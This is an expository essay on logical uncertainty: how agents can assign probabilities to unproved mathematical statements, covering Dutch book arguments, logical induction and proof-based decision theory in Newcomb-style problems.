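
Suppose A entails B, so that B is true whenever A is. B can be true together with A or without it, and the axioms tell us to add the probabilities of these two cases:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(A) is at most P(B). Suppose A is a set of arithmetic axioms that the agent is certain of, and B is a theorem that follows from them. Since P(A) is 1, P(B) must also be 1, however long the proof. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi settle whether its 87,653rd digit is odd, so a coherent agent must give "odd" a credence of either 1 or 0, not the 50% that seems sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

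Yet mathematicians often have useful intermediate credences. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a rule of thumb for whether a large number N is prime: before anyone has tried dividing it, the probability is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,591 this is about 14%. If we then find that 1,591 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the estimate should rise to about 51%, because most numbers that aren't prime are divisible by at least one of these. If we then notice that 37 × 43 = 1,591, it drops to zero. We learn something at each step without observing anything new about the world, whereas a coherent agent's credence would have been zero from the start.

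Shalizi (2021), in *Bayesianism in Math*, points out that such an agent can't learn anything from a proof. A Bayesian agent, who learns by conditioning, replaces her credence in a conjecture C with P(C | E) when she learns E. If E is a theorem, its probability is already 1, so

P(C | E) = P(C and E) / P(E) = P(C)

and her opinion of the conjecture stays the same. Zhang's theorem about gaps between primes could not have made her more confident of the twin prime conjecture. Shalizi concludes that a Bayesian agent "has no need to do math" and is therefore a very bad model of a mathematician.

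A coherent agent can still be uncertain about statements that her axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, under which coherent credences amount to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms (the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold). Any statement the axioms prove is true in every model, so it has probability 1. The usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so the agent could give "these axioms are consistent" a credence of 0.7. But she can't be uncertain in this way about the digit of pi, because it is the same in every model.

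### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) presents a version in which an agent with credence p in a statement should be willing to pay any amount below $p for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose that she has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A bookmaker can sell her both bets for 59 cents each. She pays $1.18 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, so she is certain to lose 18 cents.

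Now suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and that her credence in "odd" is 0.5. She will pay 49 cents for a bet on "odd" and lose it. The digit is even in every logically possible world, so this single bet is technically a Dutch book. But the bookmaker must calculate the digit first to know which side of the bet to sell her, or he risks losing money to her. A bookmaker who had seen how a coin landed could beat her in the same way, and this wouldn't make her 50% credence in heads irrational.

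The case is harder when the agent misses a connection between two statements. Suppose A entails B but she hasn't noticed. She gives A a credence of 0.4 and B a credence of 0.5 and treats them as unrelated, so her credence that both are true is 0.2. She will therefore accept 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A is false, and 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A and B are both true. Because A entails B, exactly one of these bets will pay, so she takes in 80 cents and pays out $1. This time the bookmaker doesn't need to know whether A is true, only that A entails B. If he had instead learned by observation that A never happens without B, he could have taken the same 20 cents from her.

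The accuracy argument for the axioms has the same weakness. If the digit is even, a credence of zero in "odd" is more accurate than 0.5 in every logically possible world, but the agent can't see this without doing the calculation. Pettigrew explains that in both arguments, the agent's mistake is to choose something worse than an alternative in every possible world, so both depend on which worlds count as possible. An agent isn't irrational just because her choice turns out worse in the actual world, since she may have had no way of knowing that it would. Pettigrew argues that the same excuse applies if she hasn't reasoned far enough to rule out some logically impossible worlds.

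### Savage's challenge and Hacking's reply

Savage's axioms for rational preference produce coherent probabilities. But in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, Savage (1967) observed that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with his theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that allowing for it would lead to paradox but could not prove this.

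Suppose the prize is $1 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. Guessing is worth 50 cents on average, and calculating first is worth $1 minus the cost of the calculation. The agent should therefore calculate only if it costs less than 50 cents. This advice is sensible, but it relies on a credence of 0.5, which violates coherence. Deciding whether to calculate also has a cost, so a full theory would need a rule for when she should stop thinking.

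Ian Hacking replied in the same year with *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which proposed judging an agent's credences only against the worlds that are "personally possible" for her. In Pettigrew's development of the idea, these are the worlds she hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. For example, a student who has just learned about truth tables might use one to check Peirce's law, which states that ((p → q) → p) → p is true whatever p and q are. It seems reasonable for her to become more confident in the law as she completes each of the table's four rows. On Hacking's view, she begins with some worlds in which the law fails and eliminates them as she works. A proof, like an observation, therefore reduces the set of worlds that are personally possible for her.

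Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent credences if the agent decides what counts as possible. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain might say that she hadn't ruled out a world with both. Pettigrew's answer uses I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a later choice, as judged by the agent beforehand. If she could have noticed the conflict with almost no time or effort before an important bet, we can criticise her for not doing so. An ideal agent, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, would have no excuse for ignorance of any theorem. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though it makes the standard of rationality depend on how much time and effort each agent needs to think.

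### Weaker rules of logic

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed a more limited change to solve the problem of old evidence, which Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* also describes as the problem of new explanations of common knowledge. Scientists often become more confident in a theory when they discover that it explains a fact they already knew. But a coherent agent who was already certain of the fact can't become more confident in the theory by conditioning on that fact.

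The philosopher David Corfield gave a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's article. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% confident that it is right. A friend tells you that your formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is zero. You already knew the area of the ring, but not that your formula gives it. A correct formula must pass this test. If you had a credence of 0.1 that your formula was wrong but would pass anyway, your credence that it is right rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

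To permit updates like this, Garber treats "theory T entails fact E" as a simple sentence with its own probability. He requires the agent to respect only the logic of words such as "and", "or" and "not", plus a rule that if she is certain of T and certain that T entails E, she must be certain of E. So she can be unsure what her theory entails, and can learn it. But she must still be certain of every truth that depends only on those connecting words. Peirce's law is one of these, so Garber's rules would not allow the student to be uncertain about it.

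In 2004 Gaifman made credences relative to the agent's limited powers of deduction. Two equivalent statements must have the same probability if the deductions available to her show that they are equivalent, but not otherwise. This fits the way people's credences change as they think, but it gives up the idea that a statement's probability should depend only on what it says and on the evidence. Someone must also specify the limits. Seidenfeld and colleagues argue against both Garber and Gaifman that a real person's gaps in reasoning need not match any tidy set of weakened rules, since she might follow a difficult proof and later make a mistake in simple arithmetic.

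### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues also consider a trick of Good's that keeps the axioms but hides part of the evidence. An assistant picks points at random in a circle and counts how many fall inside a square whose corners touch the circle. The square covers 2/π of the circle's area, but the assistant describes it to the statistician only as a region with an unknown share of the area, which she can estimate by ordinary statistics. If the assistant picks 10^16 points and reports a proportion of about 0.63661977, the statistician can be more than 99.9% sure that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows that the share is 2/π, can work out from her answer that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2.

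The statistician has learned about a mathematical constant by coherent reasoning, but only because she didn't know what she was estimating. The method therefore violates the principle that we should use all our evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that she would have to decide in advance exactly what the assistant should hide, and it isn't clear how she could do this in general.

They prefer to accept that a limited agent will be incoherent and to measure how incoherent it is. Rounding probabilities to two decimal places can make them incoherent, and so can rounding them to ten, but it would be strange to call these faults equally serious. Their measure divides the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by a figure for the amount at risk. If that figure is the size of the stake, a credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd has a rate of incoherence of 0.5, because someone who knows the digit is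 certain to win 50 cents on a $1 bet.

With this measure, they can advise an agent who is already incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three answers to a problem is correct, and her credences in them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.9. If she is offered a bet on the third answer that is cancelled if the second is correct, she can price it by Bayes's rule at 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or two-thirds of the prize, without increasing the rate at which a bookmaker can be sure of beating her. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent who starts with an incoherent prior and keeps applying Bayes's rule to new data becomes less and less incoherent and converges on the truth.

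But the measure gives her little guidance on a single mathematical statement. With a credence of 0.9 in "odd", her rate of incoherence is 0.1 if the digit is odd and 0.9 if it is even, so she can't know the rate without knowing whether the digit is odd. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, explains why this difficulty is general. The best answer to any one mathematical question is its truth value, so we can assess a method of assigning credences only over a whole class of questions. MacFie suggests looking for the method that scores best on average among those we have the resources to run.

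This raises the same problem as the principle of indifference, because one question belongs to many classes. Roughly 14% of numbers near 1,591 are prime, but among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, roughly 51% are. The narrower class is clearly better here because it uses more of what we know. A famous conjecture may have no obvious class. MacFie counts the choice of class as one reason people could reasonably disagree about mathematical credences.

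### Deriving mathematical beliefs from preferences

Seidenfeld and colleagues complain that none of the proposals from Hacking, Garber and Gaifman includes a theory of how the agent should use her modified credences to make decisions. The economist Barton Lipman had already started from decisions in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), which begins with an agent's preferences among acts, given different pieces of information. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent, a logically omniscient agent must rank her acts the same way given either one, but Lipman's agent may rank them differently.

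Suppose an agent would take a bet if told that a number is 1,591 but refuse it if told that the number is 37 × 43. An ordinary model can't describe these preferences, because the two statements are true in exactly the same worlds. Lipman's axioms allow a model that also includes impossible states, in which one statement is true and the other false. The agent maximises expected utility over all the states, and the weights she gives the impossible ones represent her logical uncertainty. Unlike Hacking, Lipman derives these states from her choices instead of assuming them.

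This links mathematical credences to observable behaviour, which Dai's mathematical intuition doesn't do. But like the representation theorems for EDT and CDT, it doesn't determine what the agent's credences ought to be. It can describe both an agent who thinks 1,591 is probably prime and one who becomes less confident that a number is prime as it passes more primality tests.

### What no program can calculate

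A designer might hope to avoid all these compromises by building a program that calculates coherent credences directly. This is impossible for any theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, note that coherent credences must give probability 1 to every true statement about what a program outputs when it finishes running. Suppose somebody had a program that could calculate a coherent credence for every statement of arithmetic to within 0.1. We could use it to write another program, D, that works like this:

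1. D calculates the credence in the statement "D outputs 1". (Programmers have a standard method for letting a program refer to its own code.)
2. If the result is above one half, D outputs 0.
3. Otherwise, D outputs 1.

If D outputs 1, a record of its run can be turned into a proof that it does, so the coherent credence is 1 and the calculated figure is at least 0.9, which means D should have output 0. If D outputs 0, the coherent credence is 0 and the calculated figure is at most 0.1, which means D should have output 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program can calculate coherent credences for arithmetic, even to within 0.1.

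A program can still produce credences that become coherent in the limit as it runs longer. *Inductive Coherence* compares this limit to the knowledge of someone who has thought forever. But coherence in the limit puts almost no constraint on the program's credences at any finite time. A program could give "the 87,653rd digit is odd" a credence of 0.99 until it calculated that the digit was even, and then switch to zero. The earlier credence would have been useless to anyone who needed it before the calculation was finished. The paper therefore requires credences to reflect simple patterns in advance, for instance that two claims can't both be true. Logical induction is a later and stronger criterion of this kind.

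Even the limit can't have every property we might want. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up after a July 2013 workshop. The result concerns two forms of mathematical statement. The first says that every number passes some test that we can carry out by a finite calculation. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. The second says that for every number there is another such that the pair passes a test of this kind. The twin prime conjecture, that however high we count there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, has this form.

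If a statement of Goldbach's form is true, it seems reasonable that an agent who checks more and more cases should grow more confident of it, with her credence approaching 1. Sawin and Demski proved that any computable sequence of credences that does this for all such truths, and also meets some plausible coherence conditions, must end up giving very low credences to some short, true statements of the twin-prime form.

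A statement about the agent's own credences shows why. Let L be the statement "for every stage of the calculation, there is a later stage at which the credence in L is below 1%". If L were false, the agent's credence in L would stay at or above 1% from some stage onwards. The claim that it stays there has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, because we can check it one stage at a time, so her credence in this claim would approach 1. But the claim entails that L is false, so her credence in L would approach zero and couldn't stay at or above 1%. L must therefore be true, which means that her credence in L keeps returning below 1% and can't settle at any higher value. The argument also works with a figure smaller than 1%.

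The result doesn't mean that the twin prime conjecture is one of the truths the agent would come to disbelieve. A designer could also avoid the result by letting the agent keep some doubt about generalisations however many cases she has checked. But the agent would then still doubt some true generalisations after checking a billion cases, which is also hard to accept in a good reasoner.

### Whether decision theory needs these probabilities

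Some people who work on decision theory think the search for such probabilities is a distraction. In an online discussion of logical uncertainty, one participant suggested giving an unfamiliar statement a credence of 50%, since there are about as many false statements as true ones of any form, then adjusting it with whatever rules of thumb apply. The same participant saw no reason to think that assigning probabilities to mathematical statements would clarify the foundations of decision theory. That view is plausible for the digit of pi, since evidential and causal agents could both give "odd" a credence of 50% and still disagree over Newcomb's problem. It is less plausible for UDT, since Dai's algorithm uses probabilities for what programs do to compare its outputs.

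Another participant doubted that uncertainty about mathematics should take the form of probabilities at all, because an agent's decisions partly determine the mathematical facts. The output of the agent's program is a fact about a calculation, and that calculation includes how the agent uses its credences. Suppose a program takes one box if its credence in "this program takes one box" is above one half, and otherwise takes two. A credence of either 1 or 0 would be correct. For program D, no credence matches the output it leads to. On this view, we can't define the right probabilities first and then give them to a decision theory, because which ones are right depends on how the agent will use them.

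A defender of logical probability could reply that the agent needs credences only about facts that her choice doesn't affect, as Savage required of his states. She would then have a credence about the digit of pi but not about her own output. This would also avoid a problem that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) raises for evidential agents, who can't condition on an act they know they won't perform. But the reply is harder to apply in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. The prediction is then the output of the same calculation as her choice, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether she can treat it as independent of what she does.

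## Logical induction as a source of mathematical probabilities

An agent who loses a bet on a digit of pi can object that the bookmaker had to calculate the digit first. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this objection in their standard for mathematical credences, which requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win unlimited amounts from the agent while risking a limited amount. They call any sequence of credences that meets this standard a logical inductor, and prove that a program can produce one.

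### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the agent's credences as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. The market posts new prices every day, and anyone may buy or sell at those prices.

The market gets theorems from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of statements. On day *n* it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The aim is to give theorems high prices long before their proofs appear, rather than giving every statement a credence of zero until it is published.

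The traders are programs too. Each day a trader produces a formula that turns the history of prices, including today's, into an order to buy or sell certain numbers of shares. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The number of shares it orders must also change continuously as prices change.

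To decide whether a trader has made money, we need to value its shares in statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A "world" assigns true or false to every statement. A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes every theorem published by then true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". We value the trader's holdings in each plausible world, including the cash it has paid or received. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

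For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader's worst valuation is a loss of $4.50 on day 9, in worlds where the statement is false. From day 10 on, the statement is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Its winnings grow without limit while it risks only $4.50, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

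A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would measure whether a statement is provable. A statement that the axioms can't settle would be worth nothing, and so would its negation. Valuing the shares in plausible worlds allows the statement and its negation to have positive prices that add up to $1.

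### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

The criterion would be of little use if no market could meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that does, by simulating the traders and choosing prices that leave them nothing to gain. In outline, it works like this:

1. The algorithm goes through a list of efficiently computable traders and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales back any order that could lose more than the budget allows.
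3. It adds the traders' orders together, so that they act as one large trader.
4. It looks for prices at which the large trader would want neither to buy nor to sell, and posts them as the day's prices.

If any efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, the large trader would exploit it too. But the algorithm takes the large trader's orders into account when it sets prices, so neither the large trader nor any efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

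The fourth step depends on the rule that orders change continuously with prices. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always profit. At 40 cents the statement is true, so the trader has bought a share worth $1, while at 60 cents it is false, so the trader has sold a worthless share. A trader whose orders change continuously can't do this. If it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, and the algorithm can post that price. If a trader would still buy at $1, the algorithm can set the price to $1, since nobody can profit from a share bought at that price. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for many statements at once.

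The algorithm needs only a finite calculation each day, but it is unusable in practice because it simulates an ever-growing number of traders, most of them useless, and there are no good bounds on how long its prices take to become sensible. It also has no method for selecting which statements to evaluate, so it is not the theory Savage asked for, one that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources could achieve.

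### Betting on the digits of pi

The digits of pi show how the criterion can fix a credence. Let the *n*th statement be "digit number A(n) of pi is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digit on day *n*. (Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential.) Suppose also that the digits are pseudorandom for the traders: if a trader picks out an infinite series of these statements by any efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, a tenth of the statements it picks will be true in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* then approaches 10 cents.

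To see why, suppose the price was 12 cents on infinitely many days, and a trader tried to profit by selling one share on each of them. Because the digits take a long time to calculate, the trader would build up more and more unsettled shares. In some plausible world, all of those digits are 7s and the trader loses 88 cents on each share, so its possible losses would have no limit.

A more careful trader could start with $1 and have only one bet open at a time. Each time, it sells a tenth of a share for every dollar it has, and waits for the digit before it bets again. With $1, it receives 1.2 cents for a tenth of a share. If the digit is not a 7, it keeps the 1.2 cents. If it is a 7, it pays out 10 cents and loses 8.8 cents overall. After a hundred bets, of which ten came up 7, the trader's dollar has become

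$1 × 1.012⁹⁰ × 0.912¹⁰ ≈ $1.16

The trader can never lose more than its original dollar, and its wealth grows by about 16% with every hundred of these bets. Its winnings therefore have no limit, which the criterion forbids. If the price were 8 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by buying. So the price can stay away from 10 cents only for a finite time.

The credence of 0.1 depends on how much computing power the traders have. If someone found a fast way to predict some of these digits, traders would use it and the prices for those digits would move towards $0 or $1. The principle of indifference also gives 0.1 for each of the ten possible digits. But the inductor's price for a 7 depends on how often 7 appears, so it would approach 20 cents if a fifth of the digits were 7s.

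### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same criterion, usually by describing a trader that could exploit any market without the property. For example, if a statement's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every statement's price must converge. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a probability of 1, so an inductor is coherent in the limit.

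If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its final price is strictly between $0 and $1. Sawin and Demski's result therefore does not apply to an inductor, which keeps some doubt about generalisations that are true but unprovable. An inductor for Peano arithmetic likewise always keeps some doubt that its own axioms are consistent, meaning that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction. If they are consistent, though, by day *n* it becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than, say, 10ⁿ symbols.

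The theorems about how an inductor recognises patterns before the proofs arrive are more useful than coherence in the limit. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. For any particular input *n*, we can prove it by running the program, which might take longer than the age of the universe. But the statement "on input *n*, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. Whenever a fast program can list a series of theorems like this, the inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the individual proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

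The inductor may still be unsure which of the three numbers the program will print. But its prices for "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" come to total about $1, because if they totaled $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out $1 and keep the difference. An inductor therefore learns how statements are related before it learns which of them are true.

The calibration theorems are more qualified. Among statements priced at around 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be true, provided the proportion converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. The statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and within each group, a remote digit of pi decides whether the statements are all true or all false. If nobody can predict the digit, 50 cents is a sensible price for each statement. But the tenth group contains a billion statements, far more than all the earlier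 groups combined, so if they are all true, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each looks badly miscalibrated. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the gap between the average price and the proportion of true statements keeps returning to around zero.

An inductor also learns its own prices. If the price of some statement is 60 cents on day *n*, then the inductor's price for "this statement costs between 50 and 70 cents on day *n*" will be close to $1, once it has learned the pattern. An inductor can also price self-referential statements, such as "the price of this statement on day *n* is below 80 cents", with a new version for each day. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents, since the statement would then be true, and sell if it were clearly above. The price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. An inductor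 avoids the contradiction that program D led to in the previous section because it is coherent only in the limit.

### Whether an inductor fills Dai's black box

Dai's mathematical intuition has to assign probabilities to what programs do. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, including claims about what programs output and whether they halt. Garrabrant and colleagues also define the expected value of an unknown quantity, such as the result of a long calculation. An inductor is the kind of general algorithm that Nesov wanted, and its criterion doesn't mention any decision problem, so its probabilities don't rest on an assumption that one-boxing is right.

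A logical inductor could also provide part of what an evidential agent needs from a prior. If we add symbols that represent observations and whose values the axioms don't determine, the inductor's limiting prices give every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of its weight under Solomonoff's prior. One inductor could therefore handle both empirical and mathematical uncertainty, at least in the limit.

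Logical induction remains a standard proposal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as "one answer" to the question of how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Logical induction is a much more definite answer than Dai had in 2009, because its criterion is exact and a known program meets it.

But the criterion barely constrains prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero. A trader could profit on day 23, but only by a finite amount, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits. We could also replace the prices on the first billion days. So on any day we choose, a logical inductor could have a credence of 0.99 that the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, even if the deductive process has already published that it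 is even.

This brings back Nesov's complaint about cheating. If an agent has to choose on day 23, a designer could set that day's prices to produce any choice they wanted, and the agent would still be using a logical inductor. The designer couldn't do this indefinitely over a long series of similar problems, but Dai's agent may face a problem only once.

A defender could answer that the final prices are what matter and the daily prices approximate them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain why such approximations are hard to use. They don't discuss logical induction, but they study coherent probabilities for arithmetic, which include an inductor's final prices. They prove that a program can approach such probabilities only in the limit, and can't even produce, for each statement, a lower bound that rises towards the statement's probability.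 If it could, its lower bound for "not A" would give an upper bound for A, and the two bounds would let us calculate the probability of A as accurately as we liked, which program D showed to be impossible.

Mercier and colleagues contrast this with ordinary statistics, where many methods are also exact only in the limit. Scientists trust those methods with finite samples because they know roughly how fast the errors shrink. We have no such guarantee for probabilities over arithmetic, so after any finite calculation we can't tell whether the result is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. This seems a serious objection to treating today's prices as estimates of the final ones. It is a weaker objection to the theorems about patterns, which describe the price of the *n*th statement on day *n*, but those theorems also apply only after some unknown day.

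Another difficulty is that different logical inductors can disagree. Whoever runs the algorithm must choose the order in which it considers traders and how much money each trader may use. Since the list of traders is infinite and the total money must stay finite, most traders have to start with very little, and early prices mostly reflect the trades of the favoured ones. The order in which the deductive process publishes theorems also matters, as does the limit on the traders' computing time. A stricter limit would give a faster but less capable inductor. These choices work much like a prior, and they raise the same problem as the choice of machine for Solomonoff's prior. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method as similar in style to Solomonoff's.

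Two inductors for the same axioms eventually agree about everything the axioms settle. At any finite time, they can disagree about statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They can also disagree forever about statements the axioms leave open, since the theorems only keep the final prices away from $0 and $1. For example, one inductor might converge to a credence of 0.7 that arithmetic is consistent, and another to 0.9.

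MacFie points out that we can assess a method only over a whole class of questions, so we shouldn't expect a criterion to fix the credence for a single digit. This suggests a partial defence. The criterion gives us a good reason to reject a method that keeps making the same exploitable mistake. But an agent who must act on one credence today needs a reason for that credence, and the criterion provides one only if she has grounds to think her inductor has already run long enough.

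Dai's theory also requires more than an inductor supplies. The mathematical intuition produces a separate probability distribution for each output that S might return, but an inductor produces one set of prices, including a price for the claim that S returns each output. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should give reasonable answers to questions about contradictory suppositions, but consider it unclear how well their algorithm does this. So even if an inductor's prices were excellent, we would still need a way to get from them to the probabilities Dai's agent uses to compare its outputs.

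### Judging choices directly

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this step by setting a standard for the agent's choices instead of its credences. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each choice. Each time, it picks an option and also estimates the reward it will get. It learns from a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

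- No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate must not be higher than its average reward.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new, remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Following it always yields that amount, so the agent can't reject the hypothesis forever and must eventually estimate its own reward at 0.6 or more. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, betting earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure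 payment nearly every time.

If the sure payment were 0.4, hypotheses that recommended the digit and promised slightly less than 0.5 would pass their tests, and the agent would have to learn to bet on the digit. The agent ends up choosing as if it had a credence of 0.5 in each digit, although the theory does not use credences.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both requirements by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round; for example, hypothesis number *i* might receive 1/(n × i²) in round *n*. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without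 limit over time, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

These repeated tests prevent the agent from ignoring a good policy forever because of an early bias, as Hutter's AIXI can with a bad prior. But they could also be harmful. The theory requires the agent to learn which option gives the highest reward in the current round, regardless of what happens later, so it does not rule out testing a hypothesis whose advice would ruin all future rounds.

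The theory handles problems that refer to the agent's own choice well. In one, option 0 gives a certain reward of 0.5, while option 1 gives 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent runs into a contradiction, because if it knows that it will choose option 0, option 1 looks better, and vice versa. But any agent that chooses option 1 receives nothing. A hypothesis that recommends option 0 and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so an agent that meets the two requirements learns to choose option 0 nearly every time.

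By similar reasoning, such agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, a hypothesis that recommends one box and estimates a reward of $1 million proves accurate whenever the agent tests it, while two-boxing yields only $1,000. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although the theorem that shows this also allows many other outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in such cases, even though the agents don't calculate expected utilities from conditional probabilities. They add that, as far as they know, decision theorists have never given a formal account of how to assign those probabilities in problems like Newcomb's.

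This result is unlikely to persuade a two-boxer. The agent learns only from the rewards it receives, and the theory doesn't define what it would have received from another option in the same round. The two-boxer's usual complaint, that anyone who takes one box gives up $1,000, therefore can't be stated within the theory. Oesterheld and colleagues leave out such comparisons deliberately. They object to the usual standard for learning, which requires the agent to have little regret about the options it didn't choose, partly because meeting that standard can reduce the rewards the agent gets. Their motive is reasonable, but leaving out these comparisons means that the theory doesn't provide neutral support for one-boxing.

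The theory has primitives of its own. Somebody must choose the set of hypotheses and decide how to share out the allowances. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the set of hypotheses to the set of possibilities that a Bayesian prior gives weight to. The agent always needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, so it can't consider every hypothesis as complex as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues also say that no theory, including theirs, can determine what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. An agent that meets their requirements must learn to bet well on remote digits in the long run, but it may bet badly on the first one, and it may take both boxes the first time it meets the predictor.

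## Agents that choose by proof instead of probability

An agent that meets Newcomb's predictor for the first time has no earlier rounds to learn from. But if it can read its own program and the program that describes the world, it may be able to prove what each act would lead to, and then it needs no probabilities. Between 2010 and 2012 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, working with Nesov and others on LessWrong, used this idea to write versions of UDT that replace Dai's mathematical intuition with a search for proofs.

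In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) say the goal of such work is a complete procedure for identifying the best act, even if no computer could run it, because having one would show that we understood what a good decision is.

### Searching for proofs

In the first version, which Slepnev (2010) described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the world is a program that runs the agent's program as one of its parts and returns a utility. The agent works like this:

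1. It uses a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, and a fixed maximum length for proofs.
2. It looks through all proofs up to that length for theorems of the form "if my output is *a*, the utility is *u*".
3. It picks the theorem with the highest *u*.
4. It returns the *a* in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent's code twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. Both runs give the same output, so the agent can prove "if my output is one box, the utility is 1,000,000" and "if my output is two boxes, the utility is 1,000", and it takes one box. The proofs are short because they depend only on the world's code, not on how the agent decides.

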